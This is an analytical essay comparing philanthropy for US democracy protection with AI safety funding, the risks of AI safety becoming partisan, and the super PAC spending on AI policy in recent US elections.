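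*Donating to help Democrats win in the 2024 elections*, a guide that drew partly on Focus for Democracy's research, recommended Working America, which canvasses working-class neighbourhoods all year, and the Voter Participation Center, which posts official-looking letters about how to register. The Center can test a mailing like this with a randomised trial, sending letters to some people chosen at random and comparing their turnout with that of people who weren't sent one. Focus for Democracy explains in *Cost Effectiveness* that it uses such trials where it can, and that the organisations usually ran the trials on their own programmes.

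Mailing a pre-filled registration form costs about 50 cents, but most forms don't produce a vote. In an example based on 2020, Focus for Democracy's *How We Calculate the Cost of a Vote* estimates that $1,000 registers about 50 people and produces 7 extra votes, or about $142 per vote. That year's mailing programmes ranged from $100 to $300 per vote.

This is much better evidence than most democracy groups have, but it only covers votes. At $142 per vote, $10 million would add about 70,000 votes. Whether they make erosion less likely depends on where the voters live, whom they support and how close the race is. The Minnesota recount was decided by 317 votes. Adding that many would have cost about $45,000, but only if every new voter had backed the same party, and that seat didn't affect who controls the House.

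The wider research has the same gap. 3ie (2023), which reviews evidence on development programmes, mapped 194 studies of political competition, including 68 completed ones on informing voters and getting them to the polls. The most common outcomes were turnout and voting behaviour, followed by voters' knowledge, and a country can do well on all of these while its courts get weaker.

### How much money is already there

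*Field in Focus* (Griffin, Lobeck and colleagues, 2024) estimated that foundations spent $2.7 billion to $3.4 billion a year on US democracy in 2021–22. The most complete public database of grants listed only $1.7 billion for the two years together. On average, it missed 53 per cent of the giving that ten foundations reported. The researchers combined the database with foundations' internal records and survey totals from 37 foundations, then estimated the rest.

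The total depends on what counts as democracy work. In the same survey, 70 per cent of funders said they paid for social and racial justice work, which many people would not count as democracy work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy published a broader count of $9.7 billion for 2022, which included donor-advised funds and organisations that pass money on to others.

Funders have continued to commit new money to protecting democracy. MacArthur Foundation's *Committing $100 Million to Protect Democracy* (2026) announced grants for nonpartisan groups, including $10 million each for the Campaign Legal Center and the Democracy Forward Foundation, both of which litigate. Democracy Fund (2025) surveyed 337 democracy funders and advisers over a year, and most respondents in the latest wave expected to maintain or increase their giving in 2026.

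AI safety has less money, but it's catching up quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which gives no separate total for governance. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January, offered grants that were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. Other funders add to the total, including Longview Philanthropy, which directed more than $60 million in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

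These figures cover different years and different kinds of work, but they show how fast neglectedness can change. A $10 million grant is about 0.3 per cent of the $3 billion that US philanthropy gives to democracy in a year. The same grant would have been nearly 3 per cent of Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025, and would be about 1 per cent in 2026. On neglectedness alone, the advantage of giving to AI has shrunk from more than eightfold to about threefold in a year, and counting other AI funders would shrink it further. AI governance may still be more neglected than AI safety as a whole, but these totals don't show whether it is.

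### Are parts of the democracy field neglected?

A crowded field can still have neglected parts. Funders told Griffin and colleagues that election administration and work on misinformation most needed more money, even though 73 per cent of them already funded the first and 59 per cent the second. Funders often want more money for the things they fund, which weakens this evidence.

The timing of donations may be a bigger problem. Democracy Funders Network complains that donors give heavily in election years and then stop, which leaves little for local journalism or reducing polarisation. Almost all the funders in Democracy Fund's survey agreed that election money has historically come too late. But foundations seem steadier than other donors. In Griffin and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent gave more in 2021–22 than in the two years around the 2020 presidential election. If individual donors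 lose interest after the midterms, 2027 could be a good year to pay for work that needs to be ready by 2028.

Democracy work abroad may also have become more neglected. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the Trump administration dismantled much of America's support for democracy in other countries, and Hivos' *New Approaches to Defending Global Civil Society* (2026) reports that most European donors are cutting theirs too. Someone who values democracy for its own sake might therefore do more good outside the United States, but there is less reason to work abroad if the main goal is to make AI safer, because most leading AI developers are American.

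Finding out what works is the neglected part of protecting democracy where effective altruists have the clearest claim to be useful. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Which Pro-Democracy Initiatives Work* argues that funders shouldn't wait for perfect evidence but should make gathering it a priority. An evaluator can also improve how other people spend their money. To use invented numbers, an evaluator that cost $2 million a year and made $100 million of existing donations 10 per cent more effective would do as much good as $10 million in new donations. But Power for Democracies admits it doesn't yet know how far its evaluations improve on donors' own judgement.

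### Would effective altruists be any good at it?

Sceptics within the movement doubt that money and people should move to protecting democracy. Effective altruists disproportionately have scientific training, while politics rewards charm, contacts and a sense of what voters will accept. Good analysis is also useless if politicians ignore it. For example, a campaign may keep a position it knows is losing votes, because dropping it would upset loyal supporters.

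Others in the movement reply that campaigns need people who will tell them what the data shows, even when it's unwelcome. Effective altruists could also help choose between programmes and leave running campaigns to people with more political experience.

That is a sensible division of labour, but choosing between programmes also takes political judgement. The Chronicle article gives the example of ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. After officials in Oakland, California, miscounted a school board election held this way, opponents used the mistake to argue for repealing the system in Alaska. An evaluator who looked only at results in Oakland would miss the damage in Alaska.

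### Comparing two grants

Suppose a donor has $10 million to give to either democracy work or AI safety. "Decisive AI" means AI powerful enough to settle who holds power for a long time, and "catastrophe" means either humans losing control of AI or a small group using it to lock in its rule. All the numbers are invented.

The democracy grant lowers the chance of serious erosion by 2 in 10,000. If erosion happens, there is a 50 per cent chance that decisive AI arrives while institutions are still eroded, and in that case erosion adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The grant's benefit through AI is:

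0.0002 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.00001, or 10 in a million

The grant also does good outside AI, through fairer courts and better policy. The donor values that as much as cutting the chance of catastrophe by 2 in a million, which brings the grant's total to 12 in a million.

The AI grant pays for independent tests of new models and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 30 in a million. It does much more good than the democracy grant. The next table shows how far each number would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse that result.

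| Input | Starting value | Democracy grant wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of erosion | 2 in 10,000 | above 5.6 in 10,000 |
| Chance decisive AI arrives during erosion | 50% | never, even at 100% |
| Added chance of catastrophe | 10 points | above 28 points |
| Benefits outside AI | 2 in a million | above 20 in a million |
| Effect of the AI grant | 30 in a million | below 12 in a million |

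The first and last inputs are the most likely to reverse the ranking, because either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. On these numbers, the date when decisive AI arrives can't reverse the ranking by itself, though people argue about it a lot.

US democracy philanthropy totals about $3 billion a year, equal to 300 grants of this size. For the average grant to reduce the chance of erosion by 2 in 10,000, all 300 together would have to reduce it by 6 percentage points. An extra grant probably does less than the average one, since funders tend to choose the best projects first. To beat the AI grant, the donor would have to find a project nearly three times as good as the average. Power for Democracies says organisations differ greatly in quality, so that may be possible, but neither evaluator has shown that it can identify such a project by its effect on erosion.

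The AI grant's effect is just as much of a guess. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years, and the newest projects may be less useful than the earlier ones. If an extra AI grant now reduced risk by only 10 in a million, the democracy grant would be the better choice. Coefficient Giving, which is not a neutral judge of its own grants, says it keeps finding strong opportunities and still turns down good proposals.

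The donor could also try to make erosion less dangerous if it happens. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of serious erosion, and a grant cuts the danger that erosion adds from 10 percentage points to 9.97. The benefit is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.0003, or 30 in a million, the same as the AI grant's. Work on making military AI refuse clearly unlawful orders might do this, and the donor could fund it without leaving AI governance.

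### What funders do now, and who might move

Large effective altruist funders haven't made democracy a priority. Coefficient Giving's announcement describes rapid growth in AI and biosecurity and more money for global health and farm animals, but doesn't mention democracy. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025 and plans to grow significantly again (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). 80,000 Hours still ranks protecting democracy below its top priorities.

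Effektiv Spenden is the main exception. It runs a fund for defending democracy, but most of the money goes outside the United States because of legal restrictions. Before the midterms, Power for Democracies knew of no single fund through which small donors could follow its US recommendations. Effektiv Spenden also helped create the evaluator whose recommendations it raises money for, which is a good reason for someone independent to check the evaluations.

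Moving people would hurt AI work more than moving money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its grant-making, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. An experienced AI policy researcher who left to work on elections would be hard to replace, and would start as a beginner in a field full of experienced lawyers and organisers. The same problem applies to an election lawyer thinking of retraining for AI policy.

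## Does taking sides turn AI safety into a partisan issue?

Taking sides in elections probably makes AI safety somewhat more partisan, but presidents, party leaders and the AI industry have far more influence on how partisan it becomes. Partisanship matters because a federal AI law will almost certainly need votes from both parties. In January 2027 Democrats will be four votes short of ending a Senate filibuster, so AI governance groups will need support from Republican senators, who will be harder to win over if they start to think of safety testing as a Democratic cause.

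### How an issue becomes partisan

Most people have no settled opinion on whether an AI developer should hire outside auditors. On questions like this, they often look at which party supports the idea. Political scientists call such signals party cues. Following them is reasonable for someone who shares a party's values and has no time to read a bill.

In two survey experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) described a hypothetical US free trade agreement and randomly varied which party supported it. People became significantly less supportive when they learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party favoured it. If people respond to AI policy the same way, a Democratic endorsement alone could reduce Republican support for a safety bill.

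Trump's cues seem especially powerful. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomised experiment for POLITICO, which found that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra tax for a bill Trump endorsed. By some measures, his backing had more than twice the effect of backing from other Republican lawmakers. A clear statement from Trump about mandatory safety testing could therefore change Republican opinion more than years of work by policy groups.

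Opponents can also give an issue a party label. A company that dislikes a rule can call it a left-wing project, which may be easier than arguing that the risk isn't real. Opponents can do this even when their target hasn't taken sides in an election. Trump called Anthropic "radical left" during a dispute about two limits on military use of its models.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained how issues reach party politics. Most of the time, a small circle of officials, legislators, companies and experts manages an issue as a technical matter, and policy changes in small steps. When a disaster, a social movement or a new moral argument in the press attracts party leaders and the wider public, the experts lose control and policy can change suddenly.

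Gun control followed this pattern. Americans mostly treated it as a question of crime prevention until the National Rifle Association, at its 1977 convention, turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Gun laws later moved in opposite directions in Republican and Democratic states, although voters in both parties still support some limits, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

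### What divided state legislators over AI

The states are where AI policy began to involve people other than experts. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied four episodes of state lawmaking on AI between 2019 and 2022. They found four things that can start a partisan fight: how a bill's supporters describe the problem, what remedy they propose, who lobbies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

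In Idaho, a Republican proposed a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. When some legislators objected to the suggestion of racial bias, the sponsor refocused the bill on letting the public inspect the software, and it passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry had helped draft the bill because the software threatened its business.

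In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, a proposal to make some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity lost the support of a small group of Republicans, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

The two Colorado cases suggest that witnesses also affect whether a bill becomes partisan. A 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A bill restricting facial recognition the next year was in some ways tougher, but Republicans split over it. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

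Election endorsements played no part in these accounts, which suggests that an issue can polarise without them. But Jacobson and colleagues looked only at bills that became law, so they would have missed any that failed because of party conflict.

In a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI straight away, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation to softer oversight, against 38 per cent of Republicans. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators who received the survey answered it, so the exact figures are uncertain. The parties agreed much more about the problem than about the remedy, as they did at first on climate change.

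### How climate change became partisan

In the late 1990s, Gallup found that about half of each party's voters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans thought so.

Politicians divided over climate policy more slowly. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that didn't also set new limits for developing countries. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported a cap on emissions with tradable permits. In 2009, only eight House Republicans voted for a similar plan. McCain's support hadn't closed the gap between the parties' voters, so one leader's position doesn't always sway a party's voters.

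*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety, gives three explanations for the split:

- Fossil fuel companies spent decades and billions of dollars presenting climate change as a left-wing cause.
- The proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled things the left already wanted.
- Climate activists took positions on many other subjects, which confirmed Republicans' suspicion that climate policy came as part of a package.

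These explanations are hard to separate, because all three things happened in the same country over the same period. The treaty to protect the ozone layer also restricted an industry through an international agreement, but Ronald Reagan supported it and the Senate approved it unanimously in 1988. So a remedy that appeals to the left doesn't always divide the parties.

The chemical industry eventually cooperated on ozone, so comparing ozone with climate change suggests that industry opposition did much to make climate change a partisan issue. But few companies made the chemicals that harmed the ozone layer, and those chemicals were much easier to replace than coal, oil and gas.

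The third explanation has the least support, though it matters most for how AI safety advocates should behave. The essay offers no data on whether activists' other opinions changed anyone's mind about climate change. The explanation is plausible because Al Gore, the Democratic presidential candidate in 2000, became the country's best-known climate campaigner, but Republicans might have rejected carbon taxes anyway.

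### Where the comparison with AI fails

The AI industry is less united than the fossil fuel industry was. In 2026, money from Anthropic helped fund candidates who wanted stricter rules, while other technology money backed candidates who wanted lighter ones. It's hard to think of an oil company that spent on this scale to elect candidates who wanted limits on carbon. Both of the 2026 funding networks supported Republicans as well as Democrats, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

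Republican politicians also have their own reasons to want AI rules. Some care most about children or China, and others want to protect state power. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove.

AI's local effects also differ from those of drilling. Drilling brought jobs and income to many Republican areas, which gave their voters a reason to oppose climate policy. AI has brought data centres, and *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most urban, suburban and rural voters opposed new ones in the states for which it gives a breakdown. But people often object to data centres because of electricity or water, which may not lead them to support safety tests for AI models.

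AI might not divide people along the usual lines either. A commenter on the LessWrong essay thought AI safety might split nationalists from internationalists instead. There is some evidence for this in Congress, where members of both parties support limits on chip sales to China, but many of them would probably dislike a treaty that also limited American developers.

AI safety rules would cost some rich companies money, and those companies can pay for campaigns against the rules. The rules would also expand regulation, which Republicans tend to distrust. AI could become a partisan issue faster than climate change did, which would leave advocates less time to respond.

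### What Republicans and Democrats think about AI

In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The parties reached these similar levels by moving in opposite directions. Since 2023, the Republican figure had fallen from 59 per cent and the Democratic figure had risen from 46. If both kept changing at the same rates, 41 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats would be more concerned than excited by 2027.

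Later polls suggest that the parties kept moving apart on AI. Axios (2026) reported in May that more Republicans than Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. Democrats are also more worried than Republicans about their jobs, according to a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

Republicans and Democrats also differ over whom they trust to regulate AI. In March 2025, most Republicans trusted the United States to do it effectively and most Democrats didn't, while Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats still had less confidence in the US government in February 2026. The gap probably reflects, in part, what people think of Trump, and it could reverse under a Democratic president.

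The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that large majorities in both parties still thought the AI industry needed guardrails (Tech.co, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, 2026).

| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (June 2025) | 50% | 51% | Anderson and Bishop |
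| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (March 2025) | 54% | 36% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI effectively (March 2025) | 33% | 54% | Anderson and Bishop |
| More positive about AI than a year earlier (May 2026) | 44% | 35% | Axios |
| Expect AI to harm their career and wages (May 2026) | 32% | 40% | Axios |
| Workers worried that AI will cost them their job or hours (2026) | 32% | 50% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
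| Think the industry needs guardrails | 77% | 82% | Tech.co |

It's easy to agree to "guardrails" without supporting any particular law, and the pollster wanted people to agree. But organisations with different politics have found similar results. A University of Maryland survey found that majorities in both parties supported government regulation of AI, according to GovTech's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation*. The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, reports in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies.

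POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found that Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Harris voters but still wanted the government to impose safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that most Republican voters didn't believe having no regulation was best.

In NBC's midterm exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Those voters can't all have backed Democrats. Even if 55 per cent of voters backed Democrats and all of them gave that answer, at least a quarter of the other voters must have given it too.

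CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of those Republicans still voted for their party's candidates. Among all opponents, most voted for Democrats. Local opposition to data centres therefore crosses party lines, but it helped Democrats more than Republicans in 2026.

Local US officials were already divided by party over AI regulation before AI became a big election issue. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found in surveys from 2022 and 2023 that Republican officials were significantly less supportive of regulation than Democrats. The rival AI funding networks of the 2026 midterms didn't exist yet, so their spending can't have caused that difference.

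Voters may take their views on AI safety from party leaders. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of opinion in Germany and the United States, found that Democrats and supporters of the German Greens were more likely than other parties' supporters to want AI systems moderated, for instance to make them safer or less biased, and attributed this to cues from their parties. But the survey didn't vary what party leaders said, so the supporters may have shared their leaders' values instead. A better test would describe the same AI safety bill to everyone and randomly vary which party was said to have proposed it.

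### What happened when Nature endorsed Biden

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020, largely because of how Trump had handled the COVID-19 pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how people reacted to learning about the endorsement.

Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans online in July and August 2021. Half, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot of the article, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. All then answered questions about *Nature*, scientists and the two politicians. The analysis covered the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

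The table shows how much the endorsement message changed people's answers, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed when it gives advice | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased on contentious issues | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed when they give advice | −0.13 | +0.05 |
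| US scientists are unbiased on contentious issues | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All four changes among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but only the first was among Biden supporters. The losses were also much bigger than the gains. In a country with equal numbers of each, the average effect on trust that *Nature* is well informed would be:

(−0.85 + 0.11) ÷ 2 = −0.37 standard deviations

Reading about the endorsement also changed behaviour. Zhang offered everyone articles about vaccines and new COVID variants from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who hadn't read about the endorsement asked for an article from *Nature*, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had. The endorsement reduced trust in the journal, and there was little sign that it improved anyone's opinion of Biden.

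Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely reacted two to three times as strongly as those who were sure it had happened. This suggests that an organisation with a reputation for neutrality has the most to lose.

In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reran Zhang's analysis and tried other methods on the same data. They confirmed the large loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that it spread to scientists in general.

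If one AI group endorses a candidate, other groups may lose credibility too, and for AI governance that matters as much as the endorser's own loss. In Zhang's results, the loss of trust in US scientists was about 15 to 25 per cent as large as the loss of trust in *Nature*. Other AI groups might therefore suffer some damage, but much less than the group that made the endorsement. The effect could be larger in AI safety, because the field is small and outsiders may not distinguish between its organisations.

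The experiment can't show how people would react to an AI group's endorsement. *Nature* is a famous journal that people expect to be impartial, while most voters have never heard of any AI policy organisation. Zhang also had participants read about the endorsement, which few people would do in ordinary life. Because the survey took place only once, nobody knows how long the loss of trust lasted.

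AI policy groups also have to persuade a different audience, mostly legislators and their staff, who deal with partisan organisations every day and may care more about whether the advice is useful. But a senator is more likely than an ordinary voter to know which groups helped an opponent.

Zhang cites an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who advocated particular policies lost little or no credibility. Supporting a safety law may therefore be much less risky than supporting the candidate who wrote it, though no single experiment has compared the two for AI.

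### The argument against a second cause

The LessWrong essay describes a hypothetical astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth. She testifies to Congress and starts an institute to deflect it, but she also keeps posting about housing rules. People would start to wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid. Even if her opinions about housing were right, posting them would make her warning look like one more political cause.

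The essay distinguishes "hobby politics", such as opinions about immigration or the Middle East, from the politics that AI safety needs to get laws, export controls and treaties. When a well-known AI safety researcher gives an opinion on immigration, anyone who disagrees may trust the whole field a little less, including the people in it who gave no opinion.

It proposes three rules:

- AI safety organisations shouldn't take positions on other issues or endorse candidates, except perhaps because of their views on AI safety.
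- The more public someone's role in AI safety, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves.
- The field should deliberately find supporters on both the left and the right.

Research on disputes within AI supports the third rule. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the rivalry between people who focus on AI's present harms and those who focus on future catastrophes. They warn that conflict gets worse when people sort themselves into two opposing camps. One of their remedies is the "surprising validator", someone who openly agrees with the other side when it is right. A Republican who supports safety testing can play this role for AI safety in a way that a Democrat can't.

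The evidence for the second rule is thinner. Zhang's experiment concerned an institution endorsing a presidential candidate, not an individual giving an opinion about housing. A commenter on the essay also offered the free software campaigner Richard Stallman as a counterexample, arguing that he posts constantly about other subjects but nobody doubts that he cares about free software. The essay's author replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his cause by communicating badly. Both points can be right, because people may believe an advocate is sincere and still not want to listen.

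It's also hard to say what counts as a second cause. Some people in AI safety see their concerns as parts of one problem, such as the failure of groups to cooperate. Defending democracy is the hardest case. Democratic erosion could make advanced AI more dangerous, so someone who worries about both isn't taking up a separate cause, though a hostile senator may not care about that reasoning.

AI safety groups can judge whether a cause is too partisan by asking whether the AI argument for it would make sense to someone who disagrees with them about everything else. Making military AI refuse clearly unlawful orders passes this test easily, but a general campaign for voting rights doesn't, even if it would help AI safety indirectly. People who want to run such a campaign would protect AI groups by using separate organisations.

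### Would AI become partisan anyway?

Some people in AI safety think the field's own behaviour has little effect on whether the issue becomes partisan. The United States has two parties, and once voters care about an issue, each party has a reason to take a position that distinguishes it from the other. On this view, public attention will make AI safety partisan, so advocates should keep the issue quiet for as long as possible and get bills passed while few people are watching.

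Baumgartner and Jones's account partly supports this, and so do Trump's decisions. *As the US midterms approach, AI is going to emerge* (2026), an opinion article, argues that his executive order against state AI laws set each side's position for the midterms. AI safety groups couldn't have stopped him from signing it, whatever they had said about other issues.

But attention to AI has not yet fully divided the parties. The FRONTIER Act had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor in July 2026, when arguments about data centres were already intense. Byron Donalds, a Republican who was elected governor of Florida in November, endorsed state AI rules even though a network that opposes them had spent over $2 million on ads for him. Politicians in both parties can respond to worried voters by competing to look tougher on AI companies.

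It's also too late to keep AI a low-profile issue, since AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, according to CBS News. A low profile wouldn't always help safety either, because when only experts and companies follow an issue, the companies usually have more lobbyists.

Even if AI is certain to become a partisan issue eventually, delaying that could be very valuable. A law passed in 2027 with votes from both parties could be in force during several years of rapid AI progress. Not taking sides requires little sacrifice, so it doesn't need to have a large effect to be worthwhile.

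### Could one party do it alone?

Parties have passed major laws without help from their opponents. The Affordable Care Act became law in 2010 with no Republican votes, and it survived a Republican repeal attempt in 2017 partly because millions of people had health coverage they didn't want to lose. A party that adopts an issue also gives it staff, donors and public energy, while politicians can easily ignore an idea that everyone vaguely supports.

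Laws passed by one party don't always last. The Inflation Reduction Act, the largest US climate law, passed in 2022 with no Republican votes. Three years later a Republican Congress ended many of its clean energy tax credits early. An AI safety law might be even easier to repeal, because its main benefit would be preventing a disaster, and few voters would notice losing that protection.

It would also be hard for one party to pass an AI safety law alone in Washington for now. Democrats had 60 Senate votes for the health law, and they passed the climate law through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. That procedure covers taxes and spending, so it would be hard to use for safety testing. With 56 seats and Trump in the White House, Democrats can't pass a safety law alone before 2029. They can in states such as California, so a partisan strategy makes more sense there.

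Some people think AI safety should join the left anyway. One commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that the left already opposes building and using AI, and that safety researchers would have been more suspicious of joining AI companies if they had been part of the left. The essay's author replied that many people on the left think AI is a scam, so they reject the idea that it could be powerful enough to be dangerous. This is less of an obstacle now that some prominent figures on the left, including Senator Bernie Sanders, talk about AI as a threat to human survival. But an alliance with them wouldn't win the four Republican votes.

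### Does appealing to both parties weaken the message?

Bipartisan support is easiest to get for rules that require little. Jacobson and colleagues call some of the early agreement on AI a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step towards stronger ones, while Republicans may have accepted them to prevent that. When Illinois required employers to tell applicants about AI interviews, a Democratic representative warned that disclosure alone might do nothing to reduce discrimination while making the software look respectable.

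An AI safety group that wants to please everyone might drop mandatory tests and settle for voluntary reports, and then find that Congress considers the problem solved. The danger is greatest if the group hasn't decided beforehand which parts of a bill it can't give up.

Groups can offer different people different reasons for the same rule. A requirement to report serious incidents could appeal to one senator because it would reveal foreign theft of AI models, and to another because it would protect consumers. Republican legislators also don't always insist on weaker rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, sponsored a bill that died because the White House opposed it.

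## Is supporting candidates a good use of AI governance money?

Supporting a candidate can be a good use of AI governance money, mainly when donors give early and the most likely rival would do much less about AI. Little of the money spent so far meets those conditions. People close to effective altruism and AI safety spent heavily on two House candidates, Carrick Flynn in 2022 and Alex Bores in 2026, and both lost their primaries.

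Donors can support a candidate in two main ways. An individual may give a federal candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and anyone can look up the donation. Donors can also give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

### What happened in 2022 and 2024

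Flynn, who had co-founded an AI governance research group, ran for a new House seat in Oregon and promised to work on preventing pandemics. Most of the money behind him came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC financed largely by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, beat Flynn by 38 per cent to 19, according to *Candidate supported by Bankman-Fried-linked PAC loses Oregon primary* (2022).

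Protect Our Future spent $10.5 million supporting Flynn and $0.9 million on attacks, apparently all against Salinas, according to federal filings in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* (2022). Another $846,000 of its money reached the race through a super PAC whose stated purpose was to support Asian Americans in politics. Flynn is white, and voters couldn't see where that money came from until after the primary, as Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) reported. In total, Flynn's side spent $14 million, or more than $1,200 per vote, according to Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022).

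*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022), a post on the EA Forum, blamed Carrick Flynn's defeat on weak local ties, inexperience and the crypto money. Flynn had also voted in only 2 of the previous 30 elections. His opponents hardly mentioned effective altruism. The post still guessed that over 30 per cent of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to local politics. Not many of them could succeed, because there are only 535 seats and thousands of local politicians already want one.

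A local Democratic organiser replied that fewer than 10 Oregonians outside Flynn's family had donated to him, while Salinas had over 750 donations from the state. Anyone could have checked this before giving. The organiser thought Flynn's donors would have done more for pandemic prevention by approaching Salinas.

In 2024, Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, gave tens of millions of dollars to groups supporting Democrats, including Future Forward, the main super PAC behind Kamala Harris. Harris's loss doesn't show that the money was useless, but one donor can rarely change much in a race where both sides spend billions. Moskovitz gave the money personally, but a senator who already distrusts AI safety groups may not separate his politics from the groups his foundation funds.

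### Who paid for the 2026 contest

In August 2025, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a group that wants a single set of light national rules for AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that the group set up one super PAC to support Republicans, American Mission, and another to support Democrats, Think Big, so that it would have allies in Congress whichever party won.

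Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $133 million with its affiliates on the 2024 congressional races. Fairshake's ads mostly avoided crypto and focused on issues voters cared about. The group did the same, praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and attacking Bores, a New York Democrat, over immigration.

Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI. Two former congressmen run it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Scripps News found that its advocacy arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic.

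Both networks backed candidates in both parties, but Leading the Future's attacks weren't balanced. According to an early count by Citation Needed, which tracks election money through federal filings, Leading the Future spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, but $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. The $8 million matches what it spent against Bores.

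Everyone paying for these campaigns has money at stake. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups, which would make more money if rules were light and the same in every state. Anthropic sells AI models. Rules requiring safety plans and incident reports would cost it relatively little, because it already does much of this work, and could cost less prepared competitors more. It also attracts customers by presenting itself as the careful AI company, and tighter limits on chip exports would hold back its Chinese rivals.

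Anthropic's executives may sincerely believe that the rules would prevent a catastrophe, and Leading the Future's donors may sincerely believe that they would give China the lead. Sincerity is not a reason to accept either group's policies, so a donor should judge each candidate's bills regardless of who pays for the ads.

### What the election filings show

News outlets report different totals for these campaigns because they count different things. Super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) their independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a named candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Pledges and general ads about AI policy don't count as independent expenditures. Affiliated nonprofits can often keep their donors secret.

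Much of the confusion about Leading the Future's size comes from figures that measure different things. The group announced that donors had committed $140 million, and NOTUS reports that it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money for affiliated nonprofits. Citation Needed found that its super PACs had raised $80.8 million and reported $37.3 million in independent expenditures.

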